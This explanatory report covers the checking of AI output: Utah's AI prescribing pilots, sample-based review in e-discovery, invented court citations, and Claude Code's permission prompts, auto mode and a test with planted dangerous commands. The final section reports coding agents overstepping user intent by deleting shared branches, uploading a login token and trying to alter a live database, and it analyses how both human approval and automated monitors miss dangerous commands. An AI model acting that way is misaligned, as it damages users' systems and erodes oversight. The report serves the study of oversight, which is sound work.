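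Nolla's counts are the lowest even though its AI starts treatments instead of continuing them. The lower stakes may justify these counts, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A short list also means more cases per treatment. If it had ten products, 100 patients would provide an average of ten cases for each. The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm and provides for outside auditors vetted by the state.

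Legion's explicit pass marks require physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, but a system that only just passed could have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. Doctronic's results would have failed this test using either the 91% or the 97% figure.

But a pass mark for agreement can also be too strict. If two physicians reviewing the same request agree only about 91% of the time, as the state's slides seem to imply, a competent physician would fail Legion's test as well. Agreement may be higher for Legion's narrower range of drugs. If it isn't, the company could pass more easily by choosing reviewers who rarely object than by improving the AI. The mark would be more meaningful if independent physicians sorted real errors from differences of opinion.

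More pilots are coming, and according to the slides, the medical board was asked to help assess about 40 proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by August AI and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme.

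As of early December 2026, none of these pilots is publicly known to have left its first stage. Doctronic was still in that stage in about August, seven months after its launch. Nolla started only in October, when KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that Nolla's AI was already prescribing for some patients. The state's fact sheet on Legion doesn't say how far that pilot has progressed.

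Doctronic's progress was slow either because it had not reached 250 patients after seven months, or because it had and officials were keeping full review in place beyond that minimum. In the first case, it was adding fewer than 36 patients a month, and at that pace the next 1,000 would take more than two years. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026 and can be extended only once, by up to a year, so the pilot could end before physicians had completed the second stage.

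## Document review in lawsuits: from reading everything to checking a sample

For more than a decade, lawyers in large American lawsuits have used sample review, which is also the last stage planned for Utah's prescribing pilots. They let software reject most of a client's documents as irrelevant, then read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

### What lawyers must hand over

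In a US civil case, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute from the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers call a document that fits a request "responsive". The lawyer who answers a request must certify that the answer rests on a reasonable inquiry, and courts must limit discovery when its cost outweighs its likely benefit. The law therefore doesn't require a perfect search, but a party that misses too much can face penalties. A judge may tell the jury that it can assume the missing documents would have hurt that party's case.

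Reading every document is very expensive. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes how the telecoms company Verizon answered a government request for documents about its purchase of a rival, MCI. For about four months, 225 attorneys worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, to review 1.6 million documents. The review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 a document. Verizon gave the government only 176,440 of them, so it spent about $77 for each document it produced.

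### How the software sorts documents, and how lawyers test it

In technology-assisted review, lawyers read some of the documents and mark each as relevant or not. A program learns from their decisions and scores the unread documents. In one common version, called continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-scoring documents next, the program learns from each new decision, and the reviewers stop when relevant documents become rare. In other versions, lawyers train the program on a fixed sample and choose a cut-off score.

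Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of relevant documents among those it keeps. Lawyers can measure precision by checking the documents they kept, but recall also depends on what they discarded. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and the software keeps 100,000. If precision is 80%, the kept pile holds 80,000 relevant documents. If 1% of the 900,000 discarded documents are relevant, the software missed 9,000, and

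recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

If the 1% estimate came from finding 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the true elusion rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.6%, which would put recall between 84% and 94%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If only 10,000 of the million documents were relevant and the software discarded everything, elusion would still be 1%, but recall would be zero.

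### How good were the human readers?

Lawyers had reason to distrust computer searches. Roitblat and colleagues recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron of a lawsuit over a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The legal team thought its keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found about 20%. People on the railway's side called the event "the unfortunate incident", while those on the victims' side called it an "accident" or a "disaster".

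Few people had tested how well reviewers judged documents, even though reading every one seemed safer. Roitblat and colleagues took 5,000 documents from the Verizon review and had two teams of experienced reviewers judge them again. The teams agreed with the original attorneys on 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%. Two commercial software systems, run on the whole collection, agreed with the original attorneys on about 83%.

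Raw agreement is a poor measure here. The original attorneys had marked 90% of the sample as irrelevant, so a program that discarded everything would have agreed with them more often than the teams or the systems did. On measures that correct for chance, the systems did at least as well as the teams. They were no better at finding the documents the original attorneys had marked relevant (the systems found 46% and 53%, the teams 49% and 54%), but they kept fewer irrelevant ones.

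In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) called this comparison inconclusive because the scores depended heavily on whose judgments counted as correct. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the comparison, had settled the disagreements between the two teams. One team's recall rose from 49% to 77% when it was measured against his rulings instead of the original review, partly because any answer the teams had agreed on counted as right. That rise is far larger than the gap between people and software. Oot's rulings also couldn't be used to score the systems fairly, because one system had used them in its own work.

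Grossman and Cormack's evidence came from a 2009 contest run under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with mock requests for emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The contest's assessors were law students and professional reviewers. Grossman and Cormack concluded that two teams using software did better than these assessors would have done by reading everything. In a later paper, they put the recall and precision of such efforts at roughly two thirds to nine tenths.

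This was stronger evidence, but it had limits too. Cormack had run one of the two winning entries. The contest also let teams spend up to ten hours consulting the lawyer whose view of relevance was final, and appeal the assessors' decisions. In the previous year's contest, which had the same design, about 80% of appeals succeeded. Few of Verizon's 225 attorneys would have had such access to a senior lawyer. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, also found low agreement among human reviewers, but suggested improving human review with statistical quality control as well as machine learning.

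By 2012, researchers had shown that human readers were a weak benchmark and that expert teams using good software could beat them. Neither study showed that an ordinary law firm using an ordinary product would do as well.

### The first court approval

In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave the first court approval of computer-assisted review, in a discrimination case with more than three million documents. In his opinion, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), he declared the method "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases", provided that lawyers designed a suitable process and tested its quality. Peck cited Grossman and Cormack's study and had commented on a draft of it.

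Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery* lists the judge's reasons besides accuracy for approving the software, including the volume of documents, the cost, the openness of the defendant's process and both sides' agreement to use it. The plaintiffs still objected to the protocol, and a district judge rejected their objections in April, according to K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

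Peck's later rulings in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* and *Hyles v. City of New York* helped make the method routine and let the party producing the documents choose how to review them. Litigants then argued about how to test the results. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), one side wanted samples with 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 3,400 documents by the usual worst-case formula. The other wanted 95% and five points, which takes 385. They also disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion. The law firm Sidley reports that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered each side to validate its review, explain its method and disclose its recall for the whole process, from the original collection to the documents handed over.

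### What tests of large language models have found

A large language model doesn't need a training set of marked documents. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document and gives a reason.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of one such tool, Relativity's aiR, on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the test compared aiR with a team of 24 reviewers using an older Relativity program that learned from human decisions. An expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the older program and its reviewers had 64% recall and 39% precision.

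Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argued that these figures aren't comparable. In the older process, a document went forward only if the program marked it relevant and human reviewers agreed. Reviewers didn't filter aiR's selections this way. The table shows recall, as judged by the expert, with both tools under the same conditions.

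| | The tool decides alone | Human reviewers must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older program | 97% | 64% |

Most of the loss came from the human reviewers, who rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. But the older program's 97% makes it look better than it was, because it had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over or reading so many would probably cost too much. They give more weight to a method they developed, which learned from the reviewers' decisions on only 2,000 documents and roughly matched aiR.

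Their data also show that aiR, on its stricter setting, agreed with the expert more closely than the human reviewers did. aiR and the expert both chose 42% of the documents that either considered relevant, compared with 32% for the human reviewers and the expert. If the expert is the right judge, aiR was closer to the right answer than the people it would replace. But this is only one case, and press coverage of the opioid lawsuits may have made it unusually easy for a language model. The expert's sample also contained only 73 relevant documents, so aiR's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

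### Court orders and agreed tests in 2026

According to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no court had found it reasonable by early 2026 to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. That changed on 30 June with *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings, let the generative AI tool aiR make the final relevance decisions, and have people check samples from each category. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role.

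The plaintiffs never challenged that role, so the judge, Laurel Beeler, didn't have to decide how accurate aiR was. They asked instead for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Beeler refused because they hadn't pointed to a specific gap in what LinkedIn produced. Their only evidence was that the software would review 204,444 documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party holding the discarded documents can measure elusion, but the other side must show that something is missing before it can see the figure.

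In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal took a narrower view in December 2025, when it accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks.

A week after the LinkedIn order, Illman approved a much more demanding protocol that both sides had agreed to in *James v. Cerebras*. Under its terms, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose its AI model and all its prompts, and report any prompt change within three business days. Each side must also sample the documents the AI discards, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

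A review can meet the 3% target and still miss many of the relevant documents. In the worked example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of 75%. In the expert's sample from the Redgrave test, the older program and its reviewers together discarded about 880 of the 1,000 documents, including 26 of the 73 relevant ones. Their elusion rate was just under 3%, so they could have met the Cerebras target despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents. An agreed minimum for recall would protect the other side better when relevant documents are rare.

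### What the sample costs

Prices for AI review are hard to establish. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and on-site attorney review. Eighteen put the AI in a lower price band, and none put it clearly higher. The survey is small, and Robinson is chief marketing officer of a company that sells AI-assisted review. The prices may also exclude the cost of human quality checks. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much its customers pay once they exceed their allowance.

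Checking a sample is cheap in a large case. Under the Cerebras terms, the worst-case formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents. At Verizon's figure of $8.50 a document, reading the sample would cost about $20,000, compared with $7.65 million to read all 900,000 discarded documents in the worked example. The sample would add two cents a document to a review of a million documents and about ten cents a document to LinkedIn's smaller review. In a collection the size of Redgrave's, it would add 45 cents a document, which could use up much of the saving from AI.

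In *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, Relativity advertises a 98% cut in attorney review time, based on the Redgrave test. Much of that saving was possible without a language model, because Cormack and Grossman's method required people to read fewer than 5% of the documents.

### Why sampling has lasted

Low cost is part of the explanation, but the opponent in discovery also has a reason to object. A missing email might be the one that would win the case for the other side. That side's lawyers can compare what they receive with other sources, look for gaps in conversations, and take any they find to a judge. Doctronic's patients in Utah have no one to do this for them, and the company's own physicians reviewed its AI.

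Agreeing on the sample size and the acceptable elusion rate in advance also makes it harder to let the check lapse, because a firm can't quietly read fewer documents after a few reviews go well. Each lawsuit brings new documents and a new definition of relevance, so a good result in one case is weak evidence about the next. The sample tests the review in the case at hand, and lawyers can rely on it without first proving that the software works in every case.

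These protections depend heavily on what the lawyers negotiate. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked the court for nearly the same figures that the Cerebras parties had agreed to exchange. The 2023 LinkedIn protocol required only that a party disclose its use of technology-assisted review. LinkedIn's lawyers still have to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, which gives them a reason to sample carefully, but their opponents may never see the results.

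Even when both sides agree on a test, the side that would rather not hand over documents usually grades the sample. In the worked example, if its reviewers missed a third of the relevant documents in the discarded sample and wrongly marked none as relevant, they would report an elusion rate of 0.67% instead of 1%, and recall of 93% instead of 90%. The Cerebras parties dealt with part of this problem by letting each side check for itself a sample of the documents the other excludes with search terms before the AI review.

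## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers can check a document review by sampling, but a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it. That duty remains no matter how many accurate filings the lawyer has made before, yet judges still receive filings that cite cases that don't exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on a fake opinion.

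### How a model writes a false citation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. As *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains, it is not a database of verified cases. American citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model that has learned the pattern can fill it in whether or not the case exists. In an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the reference "995 F.2d 348" is real but belongs to a different case from the one the model named.

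Models also tend to guess when they should give no answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose the ruling each passage cited. Demir removed the correct ruling from the options in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. This may be partly because developers often score models on accuracy alone, which rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

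### Three checks with very different costs

For each citation, a checker has to find out whether the case exists, contains the quoted words and supports the lawyer's point. The table shows what this might cost for a brief with 20 citations, using assumed times and a rate of $300 an hour.

| Question | What the checker does | Time per citation | Cost for 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Looks it up in a legal database | 1 minute | $100 |
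| Does the quotation appear in it? | Opens the decision and searches for the words | 4 minutes | $400 |
| Does it support the point? | Reads enough to see what the court decided | 25 minutes | $2,500 |

Looking up a real case is usually quick. If the search finds nothing, the checker has to look elsewhere, because the database may be incomplete. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, had no match for 132 genuine citations in a test by Liu and colleagues.

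The easiest check, confirming that a cited authority exists, also misses a large share of the problem. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the lawyer's or litigant's claim.

### What Charlotin's database shows

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025), a May 2026 copy of his database, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Together, the totals give a rough rate of growth.

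| Period | Cases added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
| May to October 2026 | 729 | 5.0 |
| October to late November 2026 | 150 | 3.4 |

The problem may have peaked. Robert reports that the number of filings with invented material fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The latest figures could still rise as he finds more decisions.

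In October, Vaquill counted 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 had a recorded payment of more than $1. The median of these payments was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. They include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

The high American share partly reflects better access to US court records. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian* (2026) describes one in which a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented.

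The database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. By October, it had recorded 361 cases involving American lawyers for 2026. That would be about one in 2,800 AI-assisted filings if lawyers had made a million of them, and one in 28,000 if they had made ten million. The database also leaves out false citations that no court noticed. *The New Pro Se* (2026) tries to identify federal complaints that people wrote with AI, but a complaint that looks AI-written may not be.

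### Firms that had safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. Nine days later, a partner apologized to the judge for invented and misquoted authorities in the motion, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). The firm's safeguards had missed the errors, and ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that an opposing firm's lawyers found them.

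Emergency motions leave little time for checking. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a Minnesota experiment in which about 100 law students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI, and many made it slightly worse.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on using AI and had given training to over 200 staff, but he filed a document that attributed invented quotations to real cases. Confirming that the cases existed would not have exposed the error. Catching it required reading the decisions, which he didn't do even after learning of the problem. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court did not penalize the firm but ordered him to pay $2,500, about what it would cost to read the decisions behind 20 citations in the example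 above.

A law firm that bans AI still needs to check its filings for AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer for Patent Owner Suing Valve Apologizes for AI Errors* (2025) describes a firm whose contract lawyer used AI despite its "zero use of AI" policy. Colleagues who assume nobody has used AI have less reason to look for its mistakes.

### Judges who withdrew their own orders

Two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had no part in the case. Particle News reports that a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity and an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT.

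Both judges' offices normally reviewed rulings before releasing them but skipped that step for these rulings, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Judge Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft, with printed copies of every cited case attached. The copies make it hard to cite a nonexistent case, but the reviewer still has to read them.

### What the professional rules require

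The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in 2024. The opinion tells managing lawyers to set clear policies and says that how much checking is needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer could therefore justify lighter checking of a better tool. But the opinion gives no error rate at which lighter checking becomes acceptable, so it provides no rule for when checking can stop.

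Some courts have since added their own requirements. The law firm White & Case (2026) cites a January 2026 order from a Florida circuit court that requires an AI certification on filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a wider Florida rule that requires filers to verify that authorities exist and that citations are accurate. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings also vouch for quotations and rulings. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one.

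A lawyer who signs a federal filing is already responsible for its contents, so a certificate mainly serves as a reminder. The lawyer cannot pass that responsibility to a software company. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case in which a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that errors are possible even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

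In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, proposes that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. Once the effort of checking is subtracted, the net value of using AI would often be negligible. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he argues that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

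Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he has no measurements of working time, and that lawyers have always had to check the work of juniors and experts. A lawyer replied in a comment on the article that ordinary research leads to real cases, whereas someone can waste a long time looking for a case that AI invented.

Randomized trials offer some evidence on how AI affects the time legal work takes. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), 127 law students received six assignments, and some used OpenAI's o1-preview, some used the legal research tool Vincent AI and some had no AI. LawNext (2025) reports that AI cut the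 time on five assignments by 12% to 37% and improved the quality of four.

Those times include whatever checking the students did, but they missed some errors. The finished assignments contained 11 hallucinations from students using o1-preview and three from those using Vincent AI. If the researchers divided the assignments evenly, that is one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. The trial therefore doesn't show how much time a lawyer would save after checking everything. The students also didn't risk a judge penalizing them for errors.

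Suppose AI cuts a 20-hour research and drafting job by 28%, saving 5.6 hours. In the 20-citation example, all three checks take ten hours. If the lawyer saved time by not reading the cases, checking them afterwards produces a net loss of 4.4 hours. If the lawyer read them while drafting, the research and drafting time already includes most of the checking, so most of the saving remains. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for lawyers who want AI to replace their reading.

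It is weaker when the answer lies in a document the lawyer already has. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which the debtor never responded. The tool highlighted and cited relevant passages, and people who used it worked faster and more accurately. An earlier trial with 206 law students found that AI highlighting cut the time to read a complaint by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Highlights mark the evidence in the document itself, so people can check them as they read.

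### How often the tools get citations wrong

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford researchers, who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though the tools looked up real documents before answering. Vendors have since changed their products, so the range is now mainly of historical interest, but Demir was still using it for the current products in October 2026.

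In a more recent study of general chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave eight free versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024 and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match, so these rates omit real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. The rates are also per citation, while the Stanford range is per query.

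Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with a false citation. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The study stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that newer models explain the recent fall in cases.

### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

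*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that sanctions have deterred lawyers from filing unchecked citations, because lawyers now stand to lose more by skipping the check than by doing it. Some judges disagree. Liu and colleagues quote rulings that increased penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

Cases in which American lawyers filed invented citations rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. AI use also rose. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The total could therefore rise even if individual lawyers are checking more carefully. The fall during 2026 could reflect better checking or better models.

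Under the break-even formula, a fine might change some checking habits but not others. In the 20-citation example, looking up every case costs $100, which is worthwhile if it avoids more than a one-in-30 chance of a $3,000 sanction. Doing all three checks costs $3,000, so the fine alone would not justify them even if the court were certain to find an error, though the loss of a client or a licence might. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

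Punishment is also uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of bad citations, but the majority only told the lawyer to take more care. People without lawyers, who make up about 60% of the American cases, have no law licence to lose and often can't afford a commercial legal database.

### What automatic checkers can do

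Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on excerpts from legal briefs and AI-written summaries of rulings, with false citations mixed in. GPT-5, searching repeatedly, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found fewer errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 had the most trouble with wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Newer models may do better.

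About a quarter of the citations in this test collection were false. In real filings the share is probably much lower, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose a brief has 1,000 citations, about as many as the longest one the researchers collected, and ten are false. At roughly the Claude Code rates, the checker would flag six of the ten false citations and about 60 genuine ones. Reviewing the flagged citations at half an hour each would take about 33 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The checker would miss the other four false citations, and the lawyer would still be responsible for them.

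The software itself can be very cheap. Demir tested small models that choose between fixed answers and give a probability for each. One matched the accuracy of the best generative model and cost about a cent per 1,000 questions. The number of wrong citations halved when Demir accepted the generative model's answer only if a small model agreed. But the most cautious small model also rejected 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, and a person would have to look at those.

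Free access to court decisions would also make checking cheaper, especially for people without lawyers. In Canada, where the non-profit CanLII publishes judgments from every court, a tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

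## Permission prompts in a coding agent

The user of a coding agent may have only one chance to stop a command before it deletes something, whereas a lawyer can check a citation at any time before filing a brief. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked users to approve nearly every command. Many users stopped reading these requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave most of the checking to a second AI model.

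### Why the agent asked first

A coding agent uses tools in addition to writing text. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It does much of this by running commands on the user's computer, and the access that lets it run a test can also let it delete a folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's incident log in which agents went further than users had intended. Agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database.

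Claude Code launched with a form of full review. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic relied on its users' expertise, since the average user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risk.

Even an expert can't always judge a command from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Users had let the agent act without asking for permission in 80 of these, and the prompt contained too little information in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its code.

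Prompts also take time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had one group approve or deny all 18 actions of a simulated assistant, which took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, 100 prompts a day take about 13 minutes. The agent also stops until the user answers, which can waste more time than answering does. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a developer could come back from lunch to find the agent had done nothing.

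### How users stopped reading the prompts

Anthropic reports that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of the launch, as users got used to the prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the company's first remedy, a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where the agent can work without asking. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users still approved 93% of the remaining prompts. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) recalls a joke from online forums that programmers had become "Yes engineers", whose only job was to press yes. By June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off.

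Independent surveys had similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's finished code.

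Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. In the same survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

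### Lapsed attention, or watching instead of approving?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic divided sessions into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts work until it stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

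Anthropic's preferred explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people have to be watching at least some of the time to interrupt. But interruptions could also have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Automatic approval could also have risen because people grew careless, and some of the rise may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

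In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65% chose a misunderstanding of the task and 34% chose a risky or destructive command.

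Both explanations are probably right. Developers watch whether the agent is doing the job they wanted, but many pay little attention to whether each command is safe. If watching had replaced approval as a safety check, we might expect developers who gave their agents more freedom to use other safeguards more. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this, and these developers also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Even when someone is watching, a deletion can finish before they react. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it gets harder to notice an agent going off course as commands become more complex and people run several agents at once.

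### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. But they rejected 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rejected plans show that users do push back on some requests, but they may have simply preferred a different approach. Testing whether users would notice a dangerous command requires planting one.

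### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

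Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, which stopped 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

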